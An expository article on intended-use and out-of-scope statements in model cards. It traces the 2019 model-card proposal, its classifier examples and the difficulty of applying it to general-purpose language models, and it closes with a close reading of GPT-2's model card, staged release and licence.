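# Intended-use and out-of-scope-use statements in the model cards of early general-purpose language models

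## Model cards and the fields for intended and out-of-scope use

A model card is a short document that a developer publishes with a trained machine-learning model. It covers who made the model, how it performed in tests and what it is for. The intended-use field lists the uses and users the developers had in mind, and the out-of-scope field lists uses that they did not intend or that the model is unsuited for.

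The first example cards described small models that each performed a single task. Between 2019 and 2022, OpenAI, Meta and Google wrote similar entries for GPT-2, GPT-3, OPT and PaLM, language models that produce almost any kind of text on request. Several of those entries give research as the purpose. A company that builds a product on a model described as "for research" might lose its access, break a licence, or face no consequence. The developer may also have meant the phrase less as a rule than as an admission that nobody had yet measured how the model behaves outside the laboratory.

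### The problem the format answered

Margaret Mitchell, then at Google, and eight co-authors proposed the model card format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, which they posted in 2018 and published in January 2019. Models were entering health care, hiring, education and policing with little or no documentation of what they were for or where they failed. Errors came to light only after release, when the people affected reported them. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, found that commercial face-recognition systems did not detect her face. She and other researchers then showed that computer vision systems made disproportionately many errors on some groups, including darker-skinned women, and firms choosing such systems had no document in which to check for this beforehand.

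"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposed a record of one to two pages with nine sections. The first two, Model Details and Intended Use, cover who made the model and what it is for. Five more deal with testing and data: the factors that might affect performance, the metrics, the data for evaluation, the data for training, and the results. The card ends with a section on ethical considerations and another for caveats and recommendations. Much of the paper concerns disaggregated evaluation, or reporting test results separately for each group or condition instead of as one average.

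In *Oversight of AI*, her written testimony to a United States Senate subcommittee, Mitchell (2024) gave a more practical reason for turning the idea into a card. Promotions and raises at Google pushed staff to "launch" things, and thinking ahead about harm produced nothing to launch, whereas a team could launch a card. She also expected that having to list the contexts of use would make developers think them through.

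### Three prompts on use

Mitchell and colleagues divided the Intended Use section into three prompts. Under "primary intended uses", the developer states whether the model has a general or a specific task. Their example is a plant recogniser, which might cover the whole world or only the Pacific Northwest. Developers may describe the use as broadly or as narrowly as they like, and "labelling images" is a sufficient answer for a model that does only that. This freedom did little harm while each model had one task, but it also meant that a developer could later write "generating text" and still follow the format.

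The prompt on "primary intended users" distinguishes, for instance, hobbyists, makers of entertainment and businesses. Knowing the intended audience gives a reader some idea of how well the model will handle different kinds of input. This is information about reliability, not permission, so a developer who names researchers as the intended users warns a company that the model may not work well with input from ordinary customers, but does not forbid the company to use it.

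Under "out-of-scope uses", the developer lists technology that people might confuse with the model and related contexts in which they might try to use it, and recommends a more suitable model where possible. The paper's examples include a text model "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or part of one) and an image model for black-and-white pictures only, with a pointer to the same group's model for colour. The idea came from warning labels on food and toys and similar disclaimers in the datasheets of electronic parts.

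*Model Cards for Model Reporting* proposed cards that would reach software developers when they choose a model, as a toy label reaches a parent choosing a toy. But the law requires many of the labels on food and toys, and authorities can order a recall of the products. In 2019, no such law required model cards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, also points out that nobody can recall a model once its developer has released it for download.

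Both of the 2019 examples describe a mismatch between the model and its input, and neither concerns harm. Developers have since used the field for other kinds of exclusions. The template in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) keeps the three prompts but extends the out-of-scope list to "potential misuse cases". *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024), a study of published cards, found that developers put a use out of scope either because they had not designed the model for the situation or because they judged the stakes too high for AI. Some developers excluded all production use because their model was purely for research.

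In a chart for her later Senate testimony, Mitchell reserved "out of scope" for contexts where a system will not work, and used "unintended" for contexts for which nobody developed it, where the results are unpredictable. Anybody who relies on a card needs to know which of these the developer means, but the 2019 prompt does not make the distinction or require developers to say. The line about 100 tokens, for example, could mean that the developers tried short texts and the model failed, or that they never tried them.

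The fields are often blank. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) cites an internal study by Hugging Face, a platform where many developers publish models for download, in which users found the sections on uses and limitations the hardest to write. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) examined 378 cards from that platform and found that 52.4% had an Intended Use section, but 31% of those sections had no content. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) reports that the out-of-scope field was missing from 99% of 500 cards inspected by hand, while *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found it in roughly 60% of 100 cards. The samples differ, so the two figures do not show a trend. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues found a card of some kind for 498 of the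 500 most-downloaded models. The contents of cards vary more. A keyword check in *Learning From the Best* (2026) found explicit text on intended use, limitations, risk or misuse in 12 of 18 popular cards.

### Language models without a fixed task

The two worked examples in the 2019 paper are narrow classifiers, models that give one kind of label or score. One detects smiles in photographs, and the other rates the toxicity of comments. A general-purpose language model has no such fixed output. Its developer trains it to predict the next token in a very large body of text, and the resulting program continues whatever text a person gives it.

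A general-purpose model is given a task after its initial training, by prompting or fine-tuning. With prompting, the user writes the task into the input. If the user writes "summarise this" above a contract, the model writes a summary; if the user enters a list of symptoms and a question, the same model writes something that reads like a diagnosis. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data, usually for a particular task. *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023) explains that fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, whereas a prompt leaves them unchanged and has only a temporary effect. Prompting also needs no training data and little skill, so a user can start a new use as quickly as they can type a sentence.

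Models often reach the public through downstream developers, the people or firms that build products or other models on a model made by someone else. One example is a company whose customer-service chatbot runs on another company's language model. Such a company knows its own task, so it can write a much more specific entry than the model's maker could. *What You Prompt is What You Get* (2026) proposes "prompt cards" for this purpose. Its example is a chat application about the skills of Premier League footballers. The intended use is educational, while professional scouting and questions unrelated to the data are out of scope. The maker of the underlying language model could not have written that entry, because the application did not yet exist.

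Mitchell rejects generality as an excuse for a vague answer. In her testimony she called "general purpose" a myth because the training data represent many different tasks, which people who call a system general are not specifying. She also objected to developers who claim they "cannot predict" how AI will behave and so must release it to find out. The same year, she wrote in TIME about a Google image generator that had produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis, and blamed organisations that treat all use cases as one or do not model use cases at all.

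The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes, less optimistically, that even developers often find it difficult to predict how models acquire new capabilities, and that tests before release do not reliably show how a system will perform in practice. But Mitchell is surely right about foreseeing the uses themselves. A developer in 2019 could foresee that people would ask a language model for medical advice, and could have written that down. The developer would have needed measurements to say how often the advice would be wrong and for which patients, and without them could honestly report only that this had not been measured.

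### Constraint and uncertainty

A use statement is any sentence in the intended-use or out-of-scope field, or in a section that replaces them. Two tests help to establish what such a statement achieved: whether it constrained deployment and whether it expressed uncertainty. A statement may pass both tests or neither.

To constrain deployment is to stop, change or delay a use, through the statement itself or through a rule that carries it out. The test comes down to three questions:

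- To whom did the developer address the statement?
- What follows from ignoring it?
- Is there a recorded case in which somebody stopped or changed a use because of it?

McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses*, note that model cards lack an "explicit mechanism for enforcement". Chae and colleagues likewise hold that cards can inform but cannot set normative boundaries or divide responsibility between the original developer and those downstream. Enforcement has to come from elsewhere, such as controlled access or a usage policy. Under controlled access, the developer runs the model as its own service and can refuse, monitor or cut off users. A usage policy, the developer's rules on permitted and forbidden uses, binds people through terms of service or a licence. These rules can draw on the card. McDuff and colleagues quote the makers of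 Stable Diffusion, an image generator, who released it under a licence meant to prevent misuse "as informed by the model card".

Cards can also influence people without enforcement. A product team may read the out-of-scope field and choose another model, as Mitchell and colleagues hoped. Their intended readers also included people affected by a model without their consent, who might use the card to seek a remedy. A card may also have some effect before publication, because they meant it to accompany a model only after a careful review had found that the foreseeable benefits outweighed the foreseeable risks. Such decisions seldom leave a public record, so the lack of a recorded case is weaker evidence than it seems that a statement had no effect.

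Developers register uncertainty when they state that nobody has measured a behaviour or that nobody can predict it. The 2019 format has a place for this under Ethical Considerations rather than Intended Use. Developers who cannot determine the risks of using a model should note there that they considered those risks and that the risks remain unknown. A statement passes the test only if it specifies what is uncertain. "We have not tested this model in Swahili" would pass. The line about 100 tokens fails because it presents a limit as settled. "May generate harmful content", which Chae and colleagues give as an example of the high-level disclaimers in many safety sections, also fails because readers cannot tell from it what the developers tested, which failures they saw or under what conditions.

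*Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* quotes the out-of-scope section of the model card for Falcon-180B, a language model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, which lists "Production use without adequate assessment of risks and mitigation". This statement is evidently addressed to downstream developers. It sets no penalty for ignoring it, so any constraint would have to come from the licence or from the reader's own caution. It implies that somebody still has to assess the risks, but it doesn't name any behaviour that is in doubt or indicate where to start.

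Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a model card's usefulness and accuracy rely on the integrity of its creator, and they thought it unlikely, at least in the near term, that any standard could be strict enough to prevent misleading cards. They called model cards one transparency tool among many, alongside third-party audits, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model fail) and better ways for users to report problems. A use statement depends more on the creator's integrity than a test score does. An outsider with access to the model and the test data can rerun a test and catch a wrong number, but has no comparable way to check what the developers had in mind. The main outside evidence of their intent is how the developer and the users later act.

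## How intended use shapes a classifier's card, and what changes for a general model

In the 2019 design, most of a card depends on the Intended Use section. Once developers have decided what a model is for, they can choose whom to test it on, which mistakes to count, how high a score counts as a yes, and what test material to use. Readers can follow most of these decisions in Mitchell and colleagues' two example cards, for a smile detector and a toxicity classifier. Developers of a general-purpose language model face the same decisions without a settled use to start from.

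### From the use to the numbers

Developers first choose which groups of people the tests should compare, based on the intended use and the setting in which the model will run. For a model that analyses faces, the groups might differ by age, gender or skin type. Equipment and surroundings can matter too, since a face detector may work less well with a different lens or in poor light. The card should list the factors that the developers expect to matter and those they tested, and explain any difference.

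The choice of metric depends on which mistakes matter in the intended use, and to whom. In Mitchell and colleagues' example, the operators of a surveillance system may care most about the people it misses, while the people under surveillance may care most about false alarms. Developers should report both error rates and explain which they prioritized. The intended use also affects the choice of decision threshold. A classifier typically produces a score between 0 and 1, and the software treats a score above the threshold as a yes. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, so choosing a sensible one requires knowing which mistake is worse.

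The test data should resemble typical use and also include harder cases. If a company wants a model for a workplace whose staff are demographically similar, the developers might test it once on people like the staff and once on children, elderly people and others from outside.

The smile detector's card follows this order. Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto took a network trained for face recognition and fine-tuned it to sort photographs into "smiling" and "not smiling". They intended it for adding cartoon smiles to pictures, describing pictures to blind people and finding smiling photos in a collection, mainly for younger audiences. They said it was unsuitable for detecting emotions. They tested it on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs, and reported four error rates by gender and age.

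The table below defines the four rates and illustrates them with invented figures. The example model detects 90% of smiling faces and wrongly labels 5% of unsmiling faces as smiling.

| Error rate | What it measures | If 100 of 200 faces smile | If 10 of 110 faces smile |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | Share of unsmiling faces labelled "smiling" | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| False negative rate | Share of smiling faces labelled "not smiling" | 0.10 | 0.10 |
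| False discovery rate | Share of "smiling" labels that are wrong | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| False omission rate | Share of "not smiling" labels that are wrong | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Even a model with one task has to be tested on data that match its use. The model is the same in both columns, but more than a third of its "smiling" labels are wrong in the second, because so few of the photographs show a smile. A false discovery rate measured on party photographs would therefore be of little use to someone sorting passport photographs.

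On the card, all four error rates lay between 0.04 and 0.14 at a threshold of 0.5. The false discovery rate was much higher for older men than for other groups, so the model often labelled them as smiling when they were not. It also missed more smiles among men overall than among women. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that it might be unwise to use the model for a diverse audience. They also concluded that it suited applications where finding a smile matters more than ruling one out, such as software that picks out "fun moments". They put this advice in the paper's text but not on the card, where a product team would have looked for it.

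The example also departs from the design in its choice of groups. The developers listed race, skin type, camera, lens and lighting as factors that probably mattered, but tested only gender and age, because no public set of smile photographs had labels for the rest. They chose CelebA as "a basic proof-of-concept" and did not claim that it resembled the photographs their users would have. The available data therefore shaped the tests as much as the intended use did. Because the card lists both the relevant and the tested factors, a reader can at least see which ones were not tested.

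### The toxicity card

The second card describes a classifier in Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit. The classifier scores how likely people are to find a comment toxic, which Jigsaw defines as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave a discussion. Its intended uses include supporting human moderators and giving feedback to commenters. Jigsaw did not intend it for fully automated moderation or for judging specific individuals.

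The relevant groups here are the people mentioned in comments, particularly those often attacked for their sexual orientation, gender identity or race. In real comments, words for these groups appear disproportionately often in toxic sentences, so a model may learn to treat the words themselves as toxic. To test for this, the developers put different identity terms into the same sentence templates, some toxic and some harmless. If two sentences differ only in the identity term, that term must cause any difference in their scores.

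Their metric was pinned AUC. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen toxic comment a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A model that guesses scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. The "pinned" version measures this for each group's comments mixed with comments from the other groups. The calculation uses no threshold, which suits a human moderator who needs the worst comments at the top of a list. A system that deletes comments automatically would need a threshold, and its owner would want to know the error rates at that threshold, which the card does not give. The exclusion of automated moderation therefore fits the evidence on the card, although the developers did not give this as their reason.

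The card compares two versions of the classifier. Version 1 performed poorly on comments containing "lesbian", "gay" or "homosexual", as some users had already found. Jigsaw worked on the problem, and version 5 performed more evenly across groups. Mitchell and colleagues suggested that a card at the first launch might have helped the team find the fault earlier. They also warned that the templates cover only a small set of very specific comments.

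Jigsaw's statement of intended use was already broad, beginning with "a wide range of use cases". The evaluation still worked because a card can cover many uses if they all rely on the same kind of output, and here every use relied on the same score and the same definition of toxicity.

### Taking the task away

The output of a general-purpose language model changes with its use. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) trace the difficulty of testing such a model to its training. Developers train a task-specific model on examples with known answers and test it on similar examples they held back. They therefore know what to test, can limit the tests to the inputs the model will receive, and can expect other people to reproduce the results. A language model's training examples have known answers only to the question of which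 token comes next.

A developer can measure how well a model predicts held-out text. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, point out that this measurement is useful only if better prediction goes along with something people care about, such as the quality of what the model writes. They expected this link to weaken as people used models in more varied ways. A prediction score is very little help to a hospital that wants to know whether summaries of its patient notes will leave out allergies.

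Each step in the smile detector's card is harder to apply to a general model, which has no single task. The groups to compare depend on the use. They are speakers of different languages for a translation tool and applicants for a tool that screens job applications. Even when the groups are clear, the harm may be in the wording of the output. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026), a preprint about policing, gives the example of a model that describes one ethnic group's behaviour as "aggressive" and another's as "distressed". No error rate captures this difference, so somebody has to read and compare the texts, and there may be thousands of them.

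Calculating any of the smile detector's four error rates requires a right answer for each photograph. A summary of a witness statement has no single right answer, and it can mislead by omission even if every sentence is true. Some uses allow automatic checks, such as running a program to see whether it works. Relins and Birks cite a 2025 study in which programs that passed such checks were still often unfit for use.

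A general model's card has no threshold to report, because free text has no single score to apply one to. If a downstream developer prompts the model to rate comments for toxicity from 0 to 1, that developer sets the threshold, and the model's maker cannot report it in advance.

A general model has no typical use for its test data to resemble, so developers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or exercises with a scoring rule. Wang and colleagues note that benchmarks often look little like the work people give the models, and that the same model may behave very differently depending on the prompt or fine-tuning. *Foundation models in brief* (2022) adds that a test on a particular task measures the model together with the method of adapting it, so a difference between two scores may come from the method alone.

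For illustration, a developer who reports four error rates for each of four groups (younger women, older women, younger men and older men) has 1 × 4 × 4 = 16 numbers to report for a classifier with one use. For a language model with 50 listed uses, the total is 50 × 4 × 4 = 800, assuming the same groups and error rates suit every use. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) argues for reporting results separately for each combination of user, goal and context. With three kinds of user, the 800 would become 2,400.

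A large company could produce 2,400 numbers, but writing suitable test material for each use and agreeing on the right answers would be harder. The list of uses also has no end, since anyone can add a fifty-first use by typing a new prompt.

In the sample of 100 model cards examined in *AI Transparency Atlas*, over 90% included evaluation metrics, while roughly 60% listed out-of-scope uses. At least three in ten cards therefore gave metrics without naming any unsuitable use.

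### Exclusions specific to a model, and exclusions that fit any model

Some out-of-scope entries follow from how the developers built and tested the model. The smile detector's card rules out emotion detection because the people who labelled the photographs judged only how a face looked, not what the person felt. A reader can check this reason against the training labels. It would not apply to a detector trained on people's own reports of their feelings.

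Other entries would fit any model of the same type. One of the two original examples includes "Not intended for fully automated moderation", which could appear on any toxicity classifier's card, and readers must infer its connection to the threshold-free metric themselves. Generic exclusions are even easier to write for a language model, because all language models sometimes invent facts or produce offensive text. A developer can accurately warn about either without having tested the model.

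A reader can test whether an exclusion is generic by swapping in another model's name and checking whether the sentence is still true. A generic exclusion may still help someone who has never used a language model, but it cannot help a software team choose between two models, which was one of the card's purposes.

Chae and colleagues found signs that cautions often reflect company habit. Across the 500 models they studied, whether a card contained safety-related terms varied more with the company that made the model than with the model's popularity or technical characteristics, and downloads explained less than 1% of the variation. We would expect this pattern if companies copied standard wording from one card to the next, but a company that ran the same tests on all its models might produce a similar one.

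A general model can have specific exclusions too. Developers can put other languages out of scope if they trained the model almost entirely on English text, and they can exclude questions about events after the training text ends. They don't need a complete list of uses to write these exclusions, because both describe limits of the training text.

An exclusion may also cover something the model does well. The card for CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, places facial recognition and other surveillance out of scope. Yet Bommasani and colleagues report that CLIP had learned detailed facial features from its general training and that people could repurpose it for facial recognition. The smile detector's unreliable readings of emotion give people a reason to respect its exclusion, but someone who ignores CLIP's may get a working surveillance tool.

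### Whether the format can fit a general model

Mitchell and colleagues wrote that the framework could document "any trained machine learning model", so it was not restricted to classifiers. They let developers define uses as broadly as they intended and adapt the sections to the model and its readers. The paper mentions translation and speech recognition, which produce text rather than yes-or-no answers. For these systems, a developer might compare translation-quality scores or word-error rates across groups of speakers.

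Some later work has largely kept this part of the design. Kennedy-Mayo and Gord (2024), in *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024*, proposed reworking only the section on ethical considerations. The template in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* accepts "general-purpose tool" as a primary use, but also requires specific tasks or domains and examples of real-world applications. This is a reasonable compromise because developers can test the model on the tasks they name, though it leaves open whether good results on those tasks justify calling the model "general-purpose".

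In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue that a good benchmark score does not by itself show general ability. The title comes from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world, opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outside. Like the museum, they reason, a benchmark is finite, and somebody made it in a particular place and language for particular purposes. A good score is evidence about the items in the benchmark. Treating it as evidence of general ability requires a further reason to think that those items represent all the others. Researchers call this issue construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what people claim it measures.

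Raji and colleagues found that no theory of language guided the choice of tasks in GLUE, a set of English tests that its makers presented as a measure of general language understanding. The makers collected 30 proposals through an informal survey of colleagues and narrowed them down partly by practical criteria such as licensing and file format. Raji and colleagues add that averages across tasks hide what a score means for each one. They quote the researcher Kiri Wagstaff, who observed that 80% accuracy may be enough for a botanist sorting irises, while someone sorting mushrooms to eat may need 99% or more. Raji and colleagues do not think a larger benchmark would solve this. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (2024) likewise concludes that such tests cannot characterise broad capabilities even when combined.

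This argument opposes claims of generality but does not reject model cards. Inioluwa Deborah Raji also co-wrote the 2019 proposal, and the alternatives she and her colleagues recommend include well-defined tasks, audits and disaggregated analysis, the last of which was central to the original cards. A developer who accepted the argument could still publish a card for a language model, but would have to limit its conclusions to the tasks tested.

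Bommasani and colleagues introduced the term "foundation model" for a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. They call such a model "itself incomplete" until someone adapts it, and they argue that it is hard to document fully because it has so many possible applications. They distinguish tests of the foundation model's own properties, such as its grammatical ability or its biases, from tests of the task-specific models that people build on it. Documentation could be divided the same way. The maker's card would report the foundation model's properties, and the downstream developer's card, like the prompt cards already mentioned, would add groups and error rates for the particular use.

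The proposal suits a company that fine-tunes a model for one purpose, but not a chat service, where the public uses the model directly and there is no intermediary to write the second card. The maker of a chat service has also chosen to offer a finished product, so it can hardly excuse a vague statement of use by saying the model is incomplete.

Researchers also disagree about whether giving a general model a narrow application restores the certainty that a classifier's card could offer. Wang and colleagues want regulators to concentrate on applications and their consequences, because harm depends on the combination of a model and its setting. Relins and Birks argue, in effect, that a general model keeps its problems however narrow the product built on it appears, and they recommend that police forces prefer a purpose-built tool where feasible. Their argument is strong for free-text summaries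 and assessments, but it seems too broad for a product that uses a language model only to sort incident reports into five categories. A tester can compare those labels with the correct ones, break the errors down by group and fill in the same kind of table as for the smile detector.

The most substantial reply to the sceptics is *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025). The researchers agree that an average score is a poor guide to how a model will do on a new question, and propose measuring the abilities and knowledge each question requires. They wrote 18 scales, for logical reasoning, knowledge of various fields and so on, each running from 0 to 5 or above. A language model then rated 16,108 test questions from 63 tasks on every scale. The researchers tested 15 language models on these questions and used the results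 to work out each model's ability on each scale.

In their simplified example, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the task demands level 4 on the second scale and the model reaches only level 2. In the experiments, a statistical method that used the demand ratings predicted success and failure on individual questions better than the alternatives they tried, especially on tasks and benchmarks that were new to it.

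If this holds up, the maker of a general model could publish an ability profile instead of an endless list of uses, and a downstream developer could rate the intended task on the same scales and compare the two. That would weaken the claim that a finite set of tests can reveal nothing about untested uses. But the profile would replace only part of the original card. The study dealt with benchmark questions that have gradable answers, and Zhou and colleagues left interactive and subjective evaluation for later. The 18 scales concern whether a model succeeds, and they would have to be extended to cover fairness or safety. The current profile therefore could not reveal that a classifier marks down comments containing the word "gay".

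Two position papers from 2025 address what the scores mean. *On the Measure of a Model* argues that generality can be measured as the breadth and consistency of a model's performance across tasks. This defines generality, but someone must still choose the tasks, and the objection about GLUE applies to that choice. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* takes the middle position that tests can support conclusions about a capability if evaluators first define it and then state what makes the measurement uncertain. A single question in a popular benchmark may require memory, language skill and reasoning at once, so evaluators cannot tell from a wrong answer which was lacking.

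*Evaluation Cards* (2026) attaches the statement of scope to the test, so evaluators state which use cases, actors and contexts a test covers, and which settings or populations it represents poorly. In 2019, developers started from a use and chose tests to match. For a general model, they would now start from the tests they had run and list only the uses that those tests support. A card might then state that the developers had tested the model on summaries of English news articles but on nothing medical, and a hospital would know to do its own testing before using the model.

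## GPT-2: researchers as intended users, under a permissive licence

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, a few weeks after Mitchell and colleagues published their proposal for model cards. The announcement post, *Better language models and their implications*, described a system that wrote coherent paragraphs and could also translate, summarise and answer questions at a basic level, without training for any of these tasks. OpenAI initially withheld the largest version, which had 1.5 billion parameters, because people might use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others or automate abuse and spam. It released a much smaller version for researchers to experiment with.

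The other versions followed in stages over nine months. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's account of the process, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain that larger models tend to write more reliably, so the company wanted to study the risks of each size before deciding on the next. It also hoped to give people time to become more sceptical of what they read. The technology news outlet Synced (2019) reported the release of the full model on 5 November.

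The table lists the releases alongside some of the documents and products from the same months. The product entries come from a timeline OpenAI published in August.

| 2019 | Version released (parameters) | What else appeared |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Code page with an open-source licence |
| May | 355 million | Talk to Transformer, a website where anyone could have GPT-2 continue a text; a chatbot demonstration by Hugging Face |
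| July | None | Deep TabNine, a tool that completes programmers' code |
| August | 774 million | First model card |
| November | 1.5 billion | Revised model card |

OpenAI's *GPT-2 model card*, which credits Mitchell and colleagues as its inspiration, came out in August 2019, six months after the first GPT-2 model. People who downloaded GPT-2 before then had only a few warnings on the code page to guide them, and some had already built the kinds of product the card later discussed.

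### The use section, line by line

OpenAI named "AI researchers and practitioners" as the primary intended users, in wording that Hugging Face still quotes on its page for the 355-million-parameter version. OpenAI "primarily" imagined researchers using the models to study the behaviour, biases and limits of large language models. "Practitioners" covers almost anyone who builds software with machine learning, and in early 2019 few other people could have run the code. The company also asked on the code page to hear from anyone working on applications of GPT-2, which suggests that it did not want to confine the model to laboratories.

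The next entry lists "secondary use cases we believe are likely": help with grammar, autocompletion of prose or code, fiction and poetry, games, chat bots and "amusing generations". Here OpenAI predicted how people would use GPT-2, whereas Mitchell and colleagues had asked developers which uses they intended and which they ruled out. By listing a use, OpenAI neither promised that GPT-2 would be good at it nor objected to it. The predictions were also safe, since the February announcement had already anticipated writing assistants and better dialogue agents, and both existed by August.

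In one of the two out-of-scope entries that follow, OpenAI wrote that "we don't support use-cases that require the generated text to be true", because models like GPT-2 do not distinguish fact from fiction. This reason is sound and would apply to any language model of the time. The phrase "don't support" is weaker than "forbid", since software companies use it for things that customers may do at their own risk and without help.

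The entry on uses that require the text to be true also does not cover the misuse that had worried OpenAI most, because someone who fabricates news does not need true text. Neither out-of-scope entry mentions disinformation, impersonation or spam, although OpenAI had withheld the full model for nine months because of these risks.

It is less clear how OpenAI itself applied the rule about true text. In a section on beneficial uses, Solaiman and colleagues list medical question-answering among the domains in which they had seen people use GPT-2, although answers to medical questions need to be true. They add in a footnote that the tool's author meant it as a proof of concept, not for production. OpenAI may therefore have wanted to rule out reliance on the answers while leaving people free to experiment, but someone who read only the card could not have known that.

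In the remaining entry, on bias, OpenAI did not recommend deploying the models in systems that interact with people unless the deployer had first studied the biases relevant to that use. This fits badly with the list of likely uses, because chat bots, text games and writing assistants all interact with people. The condition therefore applied to nearly everything that OpenAI expected people to build.

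The two entries are compatible if OpenAI expected chat bots and wanted their makers to test them first. But OpenAI listed chat bots as entertainment, next to "amusing generations", without mentioning the testing requirement further down. A hobbyist who found their project on the list could miss that requirement.

Those who read on would have had trouble meeting the condition. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that no standard method for analysing bias existed. OpenAI did not say in the entry which groups a deployer should compare, how many outputs to collect or how much bias should stop a launch, so anything from an afternoon of typing prompts to a year of research might have been enough.

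### What the bias probes could show

In November, OpenAI added the result of its own small study to the card. It had found no statistically significant difference between the 774-million and 1.5-billion-parameter models in probes for gender, race and religious bias. OpenAI concluded that all versions of GPT-2 called for similar caution in uses sensitive to such biases.

A bias probe is a prompt designed to reveal a tendency in a model's output. Solaiman and colleagues read at least 100 continuations of each prompt and sorted them into categories such as male, female or genderless. Continuations about a "criminal" skewed strongly towards men. In continuations of prompts that mentioned a victim, men were more often shot, beaten or stabbed, and women more often suffered sexual or domestic violence. Police suspects were most often white or black, and texts about God leaned heavily towards Christianity.

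The sentence on the card includes none of these findings. It only compares two models, which could be similar even if both were heavily biased. It is of modest use to a deployer, who learns that choosing the smaller model is probably not an easy way to reduce bias.

Even that conclusion rests on small samples. With 100 texts per model, the probes could easily have missed a gap of ten percentage points. For example, if the criminal were a man in 70 of one model's texts and 80 of the other's, the usual test for comparing two proportions would give a p-value of about 0.10, which is not significant at the customary 0.05 level. The comparison also covered only the two largest models, while the card's advice applies to all four.

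The two models did differ on one probe, which the new sentence does not mention. Solaiman and colleagues also tested how GPT-2 responded to other languages and scripts. Their example prompt is a Bangla sentence meaning "Every day I eat two bananas". Most continuations were not wholly in Bangla, and the English ones had little to do with the prompt. The largest model produced Bangla characters more often, but these frequently did not form words.

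This result would have justified an out-of-scope entry specific to GPT-2, advising against its use in Bangla and probably in other languages with non-Latin scripts, but OpenAI did not include one. Such an entry would have been more informative for a software team in Dhaka than a general warning about bias.

In the post announcing the final release, OpenAI called the probes "not comprehensive" and asked for collaboration on better methods.

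### What OpenAI said it did not know

OpenAI admitted uncertainty most plainly in the README, the introductory text on the code page, where it wrote that GPT-2's "robustness and worst case behaviors are not well-understood". It told users to evaluate the model carefully for their own purpose, particularly if they had not fine-tuned it or were using it in safety-critical applications. This warning predates the model card, since it was already in the README when OpenAI's *gpt-2* page offered only the two smaller models. OpenAI also advised people to label generated text as synthetic before distributing it widely.

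OpenAI was more specific in the caveats at the end of the card. It said GPT-2 had learned from such a broad sample of the internet that it was hard to know which disciplined tests could reveal its full capabilities or show how the training data shaped its output. It recommended that researchers investigate both questions and share their results.

That statement passes the test for registering uncertainty because it specifies that OpenAI lacked both a reliable way to test the model and the results such tests would have produced. Researchers were the primary intended users and also the people who might work out how to test GPT-2, so the entry reads partly as a request for help.

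However, a product team that read only the use section would have missed OpenAI's statement that it did not know how badly the model could behave, which appeared at the end of the card and in the README. In the use section, OpenAI presented the model's failings as settled, writing that it mixes fact with fiction and reflects the biases of its sources.

### A licence that left the choice to the user

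OpenAI released the model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, copy, change and sell the software if they keep the copyright notice. In February 2019, the GitHub user cuuupid (2019) asked in *License*, a discussion thread on the code page, whether OpenAI might choose an "ethical" licence that restricted harmful uses. The contributor who had just added the MIT licence replied that "we considered 'ethical license'-type ideas" but could not effectively enforce them through lawsuits.

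OpenAI's argument about enforcement is reasonable for anonymous spammers, whom a small policy team cannot sue. But it did not address misuse by businesses. cuuupid had conceded that such a licence would do little against illegitimate users, and hoped it would put some legal hindrance in the way of businesses. Companies can be identified and have lawyers who read licences, so some would probably have complied without a lawsuit.

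OpenAI later described the licence as "Modified MIT" and the modification was a note about generated output. The company used the same label for the licence on part of its image generator DALL-E. OpenAI's *Modified MIT License* (2021) says "We only ask that you use the model responsibly" and disclose its use, then immediately grants permission to deal in the software "without restriction". Such a request has at most moral force, because a user who ignores it keeps every right under the licence.

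On the day the largest model was released, the same contributor confirmed in cuuupid's thread that the permissive terms applied to it too. In December another user asked there whether they could use GPT-2 commercially, for example to write books. They thought the MIT licence allowed it, but a legal agreement on OpenAI's website had confused them. No one replied in the thread.

OpenAI did restrict use in its template agreement for research partners. During the staged release, four institutions studied GPT-2 with early access to the larger versions: Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. According to the summary of the agreement in Solaiman and colleagues' report, a partner could use the model only for "Approved Uses" listed in an exhibit written for that partner. It could not sell the model's services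 or pass the model on without permission. It had to report to OpenAI every four weeks and submit any manuscript for a safety review 30 days before sending it to a publisher. OpenAI could end the agreement if the partner failed to correct a serious breach within 30 days of a written notice.

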